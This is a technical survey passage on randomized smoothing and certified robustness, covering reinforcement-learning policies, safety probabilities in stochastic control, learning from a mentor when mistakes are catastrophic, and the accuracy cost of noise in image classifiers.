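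Sampling could account for much of the gap. The general method of Kumar and colleagues subtracts the same margin from every estimated probability, about 0.016 for 10,000 episodes at 99% confidence. For an outcome that occurred in every episode, this gives p = 0.984, while an exact test gives 0.9995. At B = 2σ, the guarantees are 0.55 and 0.91 respectively. An exact test at each reward level, like the one used for Cartpole, might therefore close much of the gap without a new theorem.

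Mu and colleagues also certify budgets in the ℓ1 norm, but an ℓ2 certificate of the same size already covers these, since no change is longer in ℓ2 than in ℓ1. Their extension to attacks that replace a limited number of the agent's actions is newer. To defend against these attacks, the agent deliberately chooses the worst action with a set probability.

Training can raise the guarantee too. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, observe that the certified average return of existing agents falls quickly to zero as the budget grows. They start from a simple formula for rewards that are never negative. If an agent earns at least 150 points with probability 0.99, it averages at least 150 · Φ(2.33 − B/σ) under attack, so its average stays above 100 for any budget up to about 1.9σ. This budget is hard to maximise directly, so during training they enlarge a certified radius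 for each step instead. Because this distorts the agent's Q-values, a second network learns the values in the usual way and the certified network imitates the second network's choices. For agents that choose from a fixed list of actions, they report up to twice the certified average return of earlier methods.

A policy with a high average reward may still have rare disastrous episodes. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) extends reward certificates to objectives that account for this risk. The original theorem already gives a bound for any single reward threshold, such as the one below which an episode counts as a disaster.

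### Teams of robots and shifted actions

With several robots, changes to every robot's observations count towards a single budget. If an adversary changes each robot's observation by 0.1σ at every step, ten robots over 100 steps use as much budget as one robot over 1,000. For p = 0.99, the team's guaranteed probability of success is then at least 0.20.

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) certifies individual actions of agents that must find routes without colliding. The largest mean certified radius was 0.207, for policies smoothed after training. But smoothing with σ = 0.10 cut the success rate without an attack to about 65% for every policy in the comparison. The paper therefore recommends deploying the unsmoothed policy, which the certificate does not cover, and treats the certificate as a check on how smooth that policy has become.

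The theorem of Khilji and colleagues concerns a robot that adds noise to its intended action. At each step the controller picks a centre, draws N noisy proposals around it, and executes the first one that a safety check accepts. If none passes, it tries a fixed list of fallback actions, and if those fail too, it stops. The adversary may shift the centre by Δ_t, which it chooses from the history before the draw. If

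Σ κ‖Δ_t‖²/σ² ≤ μ²

on every possible history, an outcome with probability p keeps at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − μ). The factor κ is the price of drawing several proposals, because each one gives away more about the shift. Four independent proposals have κ = 4, which halves the shifts that the guarantee can cover. Making the proposals strongly correlated brings κ down to 1.05 in their experiment. The safety check may reject proposals without spoiling the theorem because the probabilities refer to whole episodes, with the rejections and stops included.

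They tested three trained controllers in a simulator where a small robot has to reach a goal without incurring a penalty for unsafe behaviour. The certified outcome was avoiding any penalty until the robot reached its first goal or 500 steps ended. In 256 runs per setting, with σ at about 0.2, the robot did this 187 to 211 times. Allowing for sampling error, the lower bounds on p were 0.60 to 0.69. With a total budget of 0.02 for the whole episode, a tenth of σ, the guaranteed probabilities were 0.56 to 0.66.

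These figures show how modest a proved guarantee can be for a learned controller. An attack within this budget, spread evenly over the steps, shifts each action by less than 0.001. In more than half of the successful runs, the robot incurred no cost but ran out of time before reaching the goal. In an earlier version of the study, success meant reaching the goal without a cost, and not even a success probability of one half could be certified.

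Khilji and colleagues state that the result doesn't cover false observations. To extend it to that case, a designer would have to prove a limit on how far a given change in the observation can move the controller's centre (a Lipschitz bound on the controller).

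## When does a policy's own noise make the probability of disaster Lipschitz?

The certificates for policies compare an attacked episode with a clean one in the same world. The attack shifts the readings or the intended actions but doesn't move hazards such as a cliff. A robot that learns from its own safe record has to compare two real states, where a state is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next. It has been safe in one state and needs an upper bound on the failure probability in a nearby state, where the hazard itself may be different.

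### Gradual choices in a world that jumps

Suppose a controller reads the pressure in a tank and opens a valve whenever the reading is below 90. Opening the valve is harmless up to a pressure of 100 and fatal above it. Without noise, the controller never opens the valve at a pressure above 90, so its failure probability is zero at every pressure.

Now the controller adds Gaussian noise with σ = 5 to each reading. At a true pressure s, it opens the valve with probability Φ((90 − s)/5). This probability changes by at most 0.08 per unit of pressure, and at s = 100 it is about 0.023. Opening the valve is harmless just below 100 and fatal just above it, so the failure probability jumps from 0 to 0.023 there. Doubling σ halves the steepest slope of the opening probability but raises the jump to 0.16.

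In general, let π(a|s) be the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and let q(s, a) be the probability of disaster if it does. The failure probability is

F(s) = Σ π(a|s) · q(s, a), summed over all actions a.

F can differ between two states a distance r apart for two reasons. The policy may choose differently, and observation noise limits this contribution to 0.4r/σ, provided that the reading moves no further than the state does. The same action may also have a different outcome, which observation noise does not affect. If q is Lipschitz in the state with constant M for every action, then F is Lipschitz with constant at most M + 0.4/σ, but no such M exists at the valve.

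False observations don't cause this problem, because they leave the true pressure, and therefore q, unchanged.

### Noise on the action, in a fixed state

Suppose instead that the valve opens by degrees. The controller intends to open it by u, and noise turns this into u + ε. The failure probability in state s is then

F(s, u) = E[q(s, u + ε)].

This is a smoothed function whose base function is q with the state held fixed. Because q lies between 0 and 1, F changes by at most 0.4/σ per degree of intended opening, and the sharper bound on the Φ⁻¹ scale also holds. Both bounds hold even if disaster begins and ends at many valve settings, and q may cover the rest of the episode, including later actions. However, later events must depend only on the setting the valve actually took. The safety barrier at the cliff broke this condition because it responded to the robot's intended stopping point.

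If a valve can only be open or shut, a controller cannot add Gaussian noise to its setting, but it can choose between the two positions at random. The failure probability then changes by at most as much as the probability of opening the valve does.

In control theory, stochastic reachability is the study of the probability that a system stays in a safe set or reaches a target. Control theorists describe the system by its transition kernel, which gives the distribution of the next state for each state and action. *Stochastic Reachability of a Target Tube* (Vinod and Oishi, 2018) calls a kernel input-continuous if, in each fixed state, the average of any bounded function of the next state varies continuously with the action. Gaussian action noise ensures this, by the argument just given. If the range of intended actions is also bounded, the paper's theorem guarantees that some policy achieves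 the highest possible probability of staying safe. *Upper bounds for the reach-avoid probability via robust optimization* (Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues, 2015) assumes the same kind of continuity for systems that must reach a target without leaving the safe set.

Input-continuity does not limit how much the failure probability can differ between neighbouring states. At a pressure of 100, every valve setting changes from harmless to fatal, so the failure probability still jumps for any fixed u.

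### When a change of state acts like a change of action

Action noise makes the failure probability change smoothly with the intended action. It does the same for the state only if shifting the state has the same result as shifting the intended action. For example, a robot at position s that intends to move by u ends up at s + u + ε, where ε is the noise. Starting ten centimetres further right has the same effect as intending to move ten centimetres further right, so the failure probability has the same Lipschitz constant in s as in u, 0.4/σ.

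A more general model is

next state = g(s, u) + Bε.

Here g gives the expected next state, and the matrix B describes how noise in each motor moves each component of the state. If B is invertible, shifting the expected next state by δ has the same effect as shifting the noise by B⁻¹δ. Let b be the smallest distance that one unit of noise moves the state, over all directions of the noise (the smallest singular value of B). If moving the state by r moves the expected next state by at most Gr, the probability that the next state is disastrous is Lipschitz in s with constant at most

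0.4G/(σb).

The bound therefore requires G to be finite, meaning the expected next state varies gradually, and b to be positive, meaning the noise reaches every direction.

The first condition fails if nearby states lead to very different futures. Suppose two conveyor belts meet at a seam, and in one step the left belt carries a robot a metre left while the right belt carries it a metre right. A drop begins half a metre left of the seam, and the robot's own noise has σ = 0.2 metres. A robot that starts just left of the seam is over the drop after one step with probability 0.994, but one that starts just right of the seam would need noise of more than seven σ to end up there.

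Physical hazards are often less abrupt than a rule such as "fatal above 100". Suppose the pipe behind the valve bursts when the pressure multiplied by the opening in degrees exceeds 3,000. The largest safe opening is 30 degrees at a pressure of 100 and 29.7 degrees at 101. Above 100, each extra unit of pressure lowers the largest safe opening by at most 0.3 degrees, so with σ = 2 degrees the chance of a burst changes by at most 0.06 per unit. An automatic cut-out that trips at exactly 100 could make the probability jump again.

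### The boundary of the safe set

Vinod and Oishi call a kernel continuous if the averages vary continuously with the state and the action together. They prove that, for such a kernel, the highest achievable probability of staying safe can jump only at the boundary of the safe set.

Their one-dimensional example shows how large that jump can be. At each step, the controller moves the system by at most 0.1, and a Gaussian disturbance with variance 0.001 also moves it. After each of five steps, the position must lie within ±0.6ᵏ, where k is the number of steps taken. Just inside the fourth limit, about ±0.13, the best control gives a 0.94 probability of meeting the final limit of ±0.078, but just outside it the system has already failed, so the probability is 0. Inside the limits, the bound above allows the probability to change by at most 0.13 for each 0.01 of distance. The disturbance in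 this example comes from the environment, but noise that the controller added to its own moves would have the same effect.

A recursion explains why a jump survives only at the boundary. Schmid and Lygeros (2022), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*, compute the probability V_k(s) of staying safe from step k onwards by working backwards from the last step. For a fixed policy,

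V_k(s) = 1_A(s) · E[V_{k+1}(next state)],

where 1_A(s) is 1 if s is in the safe set A and 0 otherwise. The function V_{k+1} may jump, but the noise in the next step averages over it, so only the factor 1_A can still produce a jump. A single noisy step is therefore enough to smooth all the risk that comes after it. The Lipschitz constant inside the safe set also doesn't grow with the number of remaining steps, because V_{k+1} lies between 0 and 1 however many steps it covers. The risk itself usually does grow.

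For a fixed policy, the intended action must also vary gradually with the state. If a robot intends to go left of a tree from one position and right of it from the next, its expected next state changes abruptly. The highest achievable probability of safety does not require this condition. For each intended action, that probability varies gradually with the state, so the maximum over all intended actions does too, even where the best action switches.

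Adding noise to the observations as well removes the condition on the policy. For a given intended action, let G be the Lipschitz constant of the expected next state. With noise scales σ_obs for the readings and σ_act for the actions, the two contributions to F from the beginning of this section add up to a Lipschitz constant of at most

0.4/σ_obs + 0.4G/(σ_act · b)

inside the safe set. The first term covers a policy that jumps, and the second covers a hazard that jumps in the space of next states. Neither covers the conveyor belts, where G is infinite.

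The next state can also follow a mixture of several Gaussians. Kariotoglou and colleagues use Gaussians whose centres are affine functions (linear plus a constant) of the state and action. An example is a car whose wheels grip 95% of the time and slip 5% of the time. Each Gaussian has its own Lipschitz constant, and the mixture's constant is at most their weighted average. This bound requires fixed weights, so it would fail for a patch of ice with a sharp edge, where the chance of slipping jumps.

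### Noise that doesn't reach the hazard

The second condition, that the noise reaches every direction, also appears in work on verifying systems that run indefinitely. A barrier function is a function of the state that satisfies inequalities proving that the system will reach its target safely with at least a stated probability. Earlier work showed that such a function exists whenever the true probability is strictly above the stated one, but it might be discontinuous, which makes it hard to compute. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) proves that a continuous one exists if, from every relevant state, the next state is very unlikely to land in any region of very small volume.

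The proof approximates the jumping function from below by continuous functions. These can be made close to it everywhere except in a region of tiny volume, and the condition ensures that the system seldom lands there. Xue notes that noise with a bounded density satisfies this condition if it enters through invertible matrices whose inverses stay bounded, which in the notation above means that b stays away from zero. The theorem also requires that a single step never take the system outside a bounded region, so a designer would have to cut off the tails of Gaussian noise.

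A policy's own noise enters only through its motors, and many machines, called underactuated, have fewer motors than directions in which they can come to harm. The following examples do not come from the reachability papers. A cart drives along a ledge with a drop on its left, and its motor can only push it forwards or backwards. Noise in the motor never moves the cart sideways, so b is zero. However much noise the motor adds, the cart is safe if it starts a millimetre inside the edge and falls if it starts a millimetre outside. If the only hazard were a wall straight ahead, the same noise would be enough to make the probability of disaster Lipschitz, because the cart's sideways position would not matter.

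Noise in a policy's actions sometimes takes more than one tick to affect the part of the state that matters. For example, a vehicle might add noise to its acceleration. At each tick of 0.1 seconds, its position changes by its current velocity times 0.1, and its velocity changes by its acceleration times 0.1. The noise therefore changes the velocity at the end of the tick, but changes the position only one tick later. In this example, a bridge ahead opens at a known moment, and the vehicle must not be on it then. The table assumes a fixed plan of accelerations with fresh noise of σ = 1 metre per second squared at each tick.

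| Time until the bridge opens | Standard deviation of the position | Largest change in failure probability per centimetre of starting position |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0 | can jump |
| 0.2 seconds | 1 cm | 0.40 |
| 0.5 seconds | 5.5 cm | 0.07 |
| 1 second | 17 cm | 0.024 |
| 2 seconds | 50 cm | 0.008 |

In a linear system, the noise eventually reaches every direction if the system is controllable, meaning that the controls could steer it in every direction given enough steps. The vehicle is controllable, but the cart is not. A cliff that is always present is harder to handle than the bridge, because the probability of going over during the first tick still jumps as the starting position changes.

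### Why a learner needs risk to be gradual

Plaut and colleagues study an agent that must learn when any mistake could be catastrophic. At each step it observes an input x and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who then demonstrates the action m(x). Let μ(x, a) be the chance that taking action a on input x avoids catastrophe in that step. The agent never observes μ, and its chance of surviving T steps is the product of the T values of μ. Its regret is the mentor's chance of surviving the same inputs minus the agent's. The goal is for regret to approach zero as T grows, while the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of steps.

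The agent can skip a question only if an answer in one situation is useful in another. The condition that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization states how useful it has to be. For some constant L and all inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

On the left, the agent is in situation x in both cases. It takes the mentor's action for x in one and the action it learned at x′ in the other.

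Lipschitz risk implies local generalization if the mentor is optimal. Suppose that, for every action, μ is Lipschitz in x with constant L. Taking the action m(x′) at x is then at most L‖x − x′‖ less safe than taking it at x′. Because the mentor is optimal, m(x′) is at least as safe at x′ as m(x) would be. Taking m(x) at x′ is in turn at most L‖x − x′‖ less safe than taking it at x. Local generalization therefore holds with constant 2L. The argument fails for a careless mentor. If the mentor acts safely at x and recklessly at x′, copying the reckless action at x can be disastrous however close x and x′ are.

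Without local generalization, catastrophe is nearly certain in the worst case. Plaut and colleagues prove this even for inputs drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, rather than chosen by an adversary. In their example, there are two actions, and choosing differently from the mentor is always catastrophic. The mentor takes action 1 in one short interval and action 0 everywhere else, a rule that would be very easy to learn if mistakes were harmless.

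For example, suppose the agent asks at most 1,000 questions in a million steps. The construction divides the inputs into about 31,600 sections and places the mentor's interval on one of them at random. The agent finds that section by asking with probability at most about 3%, yet about 32 of the million inputs fall in it. An agent that has not found the section fails if it takes action 0 there, but if it tries action 1 in unexplored sections, nearly every try is fatal. As T grows, the worst-case regret of every algorithm that asks questions on a vanishing share of steps tends to 1, although the mentor never fails.

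Local generalization alone is not enough. A second construction keeps it but lets the mentor's correct action vary arbitrarily from section to section. With L = 1 and the same 31,600 sections, a wrong action adds at most about one in 63,000 to the risk. An agent that has to guess in nearly every section is wrong about half the time and has about a 2% chance of surviving a million steps.

The positive theorem therefore also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that an agent could learn if no mistake were fatal. The algorithm keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and reduces the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It queries the mentor at random every so often, and whenever no nearby recorded answer matches the action it is about to take. The regret and the share of steps with queries both tend to zero. The algorithm doesn't need L as an input,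 but its regret bound is proportional to L.

### A mentor who adds noise

Noise can make local generalization true by design. The derivation that follows is new here and does not appear in the published papers. Suppose the mentor's intended action m(x) is a list of continuous settings and is Lipschitz in x with constant K. Both the mentor and the agent add Gaussian noise to whatever action they intend. The chance of avoiding catastrophe with intended action u is then

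μ̄(x, u) = E[μ(x, u + ε)].

For fixed x, this is Lipschitz in u with constant 0.4/σ. Putting in the mentor's intended actions at x and x′ gives

|μ̄(x, m(x)) − μ̄(x, m(x′))| ≤ (0.4/σ) · ‖m(x) − m(x′)‖ ≤ (0.4K/σ) · ‖x − x′‖.

This is local generalization for the noisy problem, with L ≈ 0.4K/σ. It needs no condition on the dynamics, because both terms on the left concern the same situation x. The dynamics can therefore change abruptly between x and x′, as they do at the valve. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, but the proof doesn't cover a mentor who switches abruptly between distant actions, as in the impossibility construction.

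For example, suppose a driver's intended steering angle changes by at most two degrees per metre of the car's position, and σ is one degree. L is then 0.8 per metre, so an agent that copies the angle intended for a position ten centimetres away could raise the failure probability by up to 0.08. The sharper bound is much smaller when the driver rarely fails. If the noisy driver fails once in 10,000 steps, the agent fails at most about 2.2 times in 10,000.

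The agent has to record the angle the mentor intended. If it copied the mentor's noisy angle and then added its own noise, the total noise would have standard deviation σ√2, and the comparison would no longer hold.

The drawback is that regret now compares the agent with a mentor who adds noise. A mentor who might drive along a cliff edge indefinitely without noise would soon fall with it, and an agent that fell just as soon would have no regret. Even a noisy mentor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each step survives 10,000 steps with probability 0.37 and 100,000 steps with probability 0.00005. Plaut and colleagues point out that their guarantee becomes trivial if the mentor's own chance of survival tends to zero, and they argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe. Reducing the noise would make the mentor safer, but it would also increase L.

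### Do the published theorems cover continuous actions?

The learning theorem does not yet apply to the noisy driver, because Plaut and colleagues assume a finite set of actions. Their algorithm searches for a nearby input at which the mentor took exactly the action it now proposes, and with continuous steering angles it would almost never find one. Their bound for many actions also multiplies the regret by the number of actions.

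*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents whose actions determine which states they meet later. These agents must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. An agent's average regret per step and the share of steps on which it asks for help both tend to zero, even with infinitely many states and no resets. But this result also relies on local generalization and assumes a finite set of actions.

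Rounding the intended angles to a grid doesn't solve the problem. With a grid spacing of h, two neighbouring inputs can have intended angles h apart, which can add 0.4h/σ to the failure probability no matter how close the inputs are. A finer grid reduces this increase but contains more actions, and the bound on the number of mistakes grows in proportion to that number. For a single steering angle, the two effects cancel, so the published bounds give vanishing regret only if the agent asks for help at practically every step. Learning with continuous actions may still be possible, because a better analysis might not count every grid point as a separate action.

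Another arrangement does fit the theorem for avoiding catastrophe. The mentor and the agent choose from a short menu of intended actions, such as five steering angles, and add Gaussian noise to the choice. If the expected next state varies gradually and the noise reaches every direction in one step, the failure probability for each menu item is Lipschitz in the state with constant 0.4G/(σb). By the argument for optimal mentors, a mentor who always picks the safest item, taking the noise into account, satisfies local generalization with twice that constant, even if the choice jumps between neighbouring states. The theorem's other conditions, on the inputs and the class of policies, still have to hold. The vehicle with noise in its acceleration wouldn't qualify near a cliff, because its risk in the first tick still jumps.

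## How much performance does the noise cost?

Every guarantee so far grows stronger with σ, but more noise also makes pictures harder to recognise and actions more likely to miss. Cohen and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on ImageNet in 2019. Their smoothed classifiers labelled 67% of unaltered pictures correctly at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.0. More noise improved certified accuracy only at larger radii. At radius 0.5 the best setting was σ = 0.25, with a certified accuracy of 49%. At radius 3.0 only σ = 1.0 certified any pictures, and it certified 12%.

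### What better networks have recovered

Later gains came partly from denoisers and stronger pretrained classifiers, and partly from training. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* starts from the diffusion denoiser of Carlini and colleagues. The denoiser estimates the noise and subtracts it, so any error in the estimate stays in the picture:

denoised picture = x + σ · (true noise − estimated noise),

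where both noises are on the standard scale. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the distance between the clean and the denoised version grew with σ. The remedy is to train the classifier on the denoiser's worst results. For each training picture, the method draws some noise, adjusts it by one small step in a direction that raises the classifier's error, denoises the picture, and trains the classifier on the outcome.

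In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) use no separate denoiser. They train one network to represent a picture almost identically at neighbouring noise levels, then fine-tune it on labels separately for each σ. With 10,000 noisy copies, their basic version certifies a picture in 6 seconds, compared with almost 4 minutes for a denoiser followed by a classifier.

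The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. The "no attack" column gives each system's accuracy at the noise scale it used for radii of 0.5 or below.

| System | No attack | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 67 | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| Denoiser with a pretrained classifier | 73 | 62 | 54 | 30 | 13 |
| The same, trained on denoised pictures | 76 | 68 | 59 | 39 | 22 |
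| The same, trained on the hardest denoised pictures | 79 | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |
| Lei and colleagues | 77 | 64 | 51 | 33 | not reported |

At radius 0.5, the denoiser and the pretrained classifier account for 13 of the 25 points gained since 2019, and training accounts for the other 12. At radius 3.0, the denoiser and pretrained classifier add 1 point, while training adds 16. The three denoiser rows use 10,000 noisy copies of each picture, and at σ = 1 a picture gets a radius of 3.0 only if at most three of those copies receive a different label. A classifier that wasn't trained on the denoiser's mistakes is rarely that consistent.

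These three rows come from only 100 test pictures, so a figure such as 74% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues had already reported 71% at radius 0.5 with a larger classifier. The improvement at large radii is therefore better supported than the one at 0.5.

Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, add noise inside a network whose layers have limited Lipschitz constants. This design does less well, with a reported accuracy of 72.3% without an attack and 55.6% at radius 0.5. The paper's comparisons with older methods need checking, because it lists ordinary smoothing at 0% for σ = 0.25 and radius 0.5, where Cohen and colleagues measured 49%.

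Even a strong classifier loses substantial accuracy to smoothing. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports 88.6% accuracy for BEiT large, a big pretrained classifier, without noise. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) put a denoiser in front of what appears to be the same network and measured 74.4% at σ = 0.5 and 56.0% at σ = 1.0. Those are losses of about 14 and 33 points, even without an attack. The loss was smaller in experiments by Lei and colleagues, where denoising and smoothing lowered a classifier's accuracy from 81.35% to 76.2%.

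### Too little noise and too much

A classifier with a single number as its input shows where the loss comes from. Suppose the base classifier answers "cat" between −1 and 1 and "dog" everywhere else. At the centre of the cat region, a noisy copy stays inside with probability

p_A = 2Φ(1/σ) − 1,

and the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The table compares this radius with the one that CERTIFY would typically return from 100,000 samples, and with the distance at which the smoothed answer really changes to "dog".

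| σ | p_A at the centre | Radius from the exact p_A | Typical radius from 100,000 samples | Distance at which the answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 1 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.99994 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.954 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.683 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| 1.4 | 0.525 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 1.5 | 0.495 | none | none | "dog" everywhere |

If the probabilities were known exactly, less noise would always give this point a larger certified radius. But they are estimated from a finite sample, which limits the radius to 3.81σ, so with very little noise the certified radius is small even if the classifier is robust to larger perturbations. The best σ for this point is about 0.3, which typically gives a radius of 0.91.

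Large noise shrinks the smoothed classifier's cat region. From σ ≈ 1.48 the region no longer exists, because more than half of the noisy copies land outside the original cat region even at the centre. The certificate also becomes pessimistic at much smaller σ. At σ = 1 the answer stays "cat" out to 0.93 from the centre, but the theorem guarantees only 0.48. The guarantee has to hold in the worst case, where all the misses lie beyond one flat boundary, while here they are split between two sides.

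If a third class, "fox", occupied everything to the right of the cat region, "cat" would remain the most probable answer at the centre until σ reached about 2.3. CERTIFY would still abstain once σ reached about 1.48, because it assigns all the remaining probability to a single rival class.

All the distances in the example scale with the width of the region. A class region a tenth as wide disappears at a σ of about 0.15, while one ten times as wide can tolerate σ = 10, so no single σ suits both.

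### Choosing the noise for each picture

Sun and colleagues found that the σ giving the largest certified radius varies substantially from one CIFAR-10 image to another, so they let the system choose σ from a short list. Ordinary smoothing uses the same σ at every input, but they proved that σ only needs to stay constant within the certified region.

One method uses a smoothed classifier to choose σ for each picture, and CERTIFY finds the radius within which this choice cannot change. A second classifier then labels the picture using the chosen noise, and its label has a separate certified radius. The final certificate is the smaller of the two radii, and the two procedures share the permitted error rate α. Certifying a picture took 22.6 seconds instead of 14.1.

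On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues tested an adaptive system that chooses between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0 for each picture and uses a fine-tuned classifier. Its certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was 48%, compared with 41% for an earlier method with variable noise, which they report as a relative gain of 17.1%. By their own figures, a fixed σ of 0.5 without fine-tuning did better, with certified accuracy of 52.4% at radius 1.0 and a higher score than the adaptive system at every other listed radius up to 1.5. At radius 2.0, a fixed σ of 1.0 certified 24% and the adaptive system 17%. A designer who knows the size of the attack in advance does better to pick one σ for it. The adaptive system is useful to someone who needs high accuracy on unaltered pictures and also some protection at large radii, because no fixed σ in the comparison gives both.

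### Which classes lose

When the cat region shrinks, the dog region grows to fill the space. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) prove that enough noise shrinks any bounded region and eventually removes it. This effect depends on the number of dimensions. They also prove that some unbounded regions shrink. For example, if a class occupies the quarter of a plane where both coordinates are positive, only a quarter of the noisy copies of an input at the corner fall inside it. With one rival class, the smoothed region begins about 0.77σ from the corner along the diagonal. This region never vanishes, but its edge moves farther from the corner as σ grows.

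Noise affects accuracy more in some classes than in others, which average accuracy doesn't show. Mohapatra and colleagues began by smoothing classifiers trained without noise. On ImageNet, noise with σ = 0.25 cut the median class's accuracy from 78% to 10%, and at σ = 0.5 at least three-quarters of the classes had 0% accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the best class had 98% accuracy while at least three-quarters of the classes had 0%, presumably because the classifier gave nearly every noisy picture the same label.

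Training on noisy images helps a great deal but does not remove the imbalance. The next table gives results for CIFAR-10 classifiers that used the same σ for training and smoothing.

| σ | Accuracy, worst class | Accuracy, best class | Average radius, correct pictures | Average radius, all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 68% | 93% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 55% | 89% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 82% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
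| 1.0 | 21% | 73% | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 1% | 41% | 1.80 | 0.32 |

The last column averages the radius over all pictures, counting misclassified ones as zero. It peaks between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, while the average over correct pictures keeps rising. At σ = 3 the classifier is right only about 18% of the time (the first average divided by the second), but reporting only the average over correct pictures would make that noise level look best. The classifier did particularly badly on cats, recognising 67% of them at σ = 0.12 but only 22% at σ = 1, where it still recognised 68% of ships.

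Noise training may not remove the imbalance, because it trains the base classifier to label every noisy copy correctly, while the smoothed classifier is right whenever most copies are labeled correctly. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* shows that the usual training loss is an upper bound on the smoothed classifier's loss. Lowering the training loss therefore helps, but the base classifier with the lowest training loss may not make the best smoothed classifier.

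Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the mismatch can be severe, using data in three clusters on a line. In a version with numbers chosen for this report, half of all inputs are dogs at position 0, 45% are cats at −1, and 5% are cats far away at 100. With σ = 2.5, a base classifier that separates the first two clusters at −0.5 produces a perfect smoothed classifier, since about 58% of the noisy copies from either cluster land on the correct side. But noise training moves the border to about −1.16, which labels more individual copies correctly because the copies overlap heavily around −1 and slightly more of them come from dogs. Only 47% of the copies from −1 then get the label "cat", so the smoothed classifier labels every dog correctly but nine out of ten cats wrongly.

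### What noise costs a policy

At σ = 1 in the first example, a vote over many noisy copies at the centre is almost always right, although only 68% of the copies get the label "cat". A policy that acts on a single draw can't use a vote to correct errors, and it risks a new error at every step. If every action has to land within 1 unit of its ideal value, ten noisy actions in a row all succeed with probability 0.9994 at σ = 0.25, 0.63 at σ = 0.5 and 0.02 at σ = 1.

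Smoothed agents also lost performance in multi-agent path finding and in full games of Pong. More noise reduces both p and B/σ in the guarantee of Kumar and colleagues, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ), so it improves the guarantee only if B/σ falls by more than Φ⁻¹(p). Suppose the budget B is 0.5 and an agent's success rate p is 99% at σ = 0.25. Doubling σ reduces B/σ from 2 to 1, so the guarantee improves only if the noisier agent still succeeds at least 91% of the time. At 91%, both agents have a guarantee of 0.63, but the noisier one fails about nine times as often when nobody attacks it.

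### Noise as heat

Training adds a further complication, because the noise changes which policy looks best. Wang and colleagues, in their work on mollification (a mathematical term for this kind of smoothing), describe the change with the equation for the flow of heat. Fix a state s, and let Q(s, a) be the expected future reward after action a. A policy that intends action μ and adds Gaussian noise earns on average

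L(μ, σ²) = E[Q(s, μ + ε)].

This is a smoothed function with Q as its base function. If we hold Q fixed and treat μ as position and σ² as time, L satisfies the heat equation,

2 · ∂L/∂(σ²) = ΔL,

where ΔL is the sum of the second derivatives of L with respect to the coordinates of μ. Adding noise therefore changes the graph of reward against action in the same way that waiting changes the temperature along a metal bar. Sharp peaks flatten first and broad hills last.

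Smoothing shrinks a wave in Q of wavelength 2π/k to a fraction exp(−k²σ²/2) of its original height. The formula printed in Wang and colleagues' paper lacks the factor of one half. With σ = 0.5, a wave of length 0.5 shrinks to about three billionths of its height, while one of length 10 keeps 95%.

This smoothing helps when the original graph is jagged. In a chaotic system such as a double pendulum, the effects of tiny differences in the policy grow exponentially over time, so the reward may have no slope for training to follow until noise smooths it.

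Wang and colleagues prove two results about the cost. Their first theorem implies that a noisy policy (σ > 0) is never a strict local maximum of L, because some policy with slightly different settings always does at least as well. So if training settles on a strict local maximum, that policy must be deterministic. The theorem covers a single state, and they note that it doesn't extend to a policy's total reward, because improvements in different states may conflict.

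The second theorem concerns recovering the reward of the policy without noise from the smoothed reward. This means running the heat equation backwards, which is unstable. There are functions as close as you like to the smoothed reward that are not the smoothed version of any reward function. Small differences in the smoothed reward can also hide large differences in the original. For example, two reward functions that differ by the ripple above, which has height 1, have smoothed versions that differ by three billionths, so training at σ = 0.5 can't reveal which of them the policy will face once the noise is off.

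They then use the uncertainty principle, a standard theorem about waves, to argue that noise narrow enough to leave the objective nearly unchanged also leaves it nearly as jagged, while noise wide enough to smooth it also distorts it. From this they conclude that chaotic problems have an optimal σ for training, which they support with an argument about the randomness of training but don't prove.

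Their experiments support this. They trained a simulated one-legged robot to stand, with five runs at each of four noise scales. Training succeeded at σ = 0.05 and 0.5 but failed at 0.005 and 5. A simulated drone with two propellers was harder to train. It stays level only if both propellers push equally, so the reward has a narrow spike at the correct policy. Even when training started from the optimal policy, performance collapsed after one round and never recovered.

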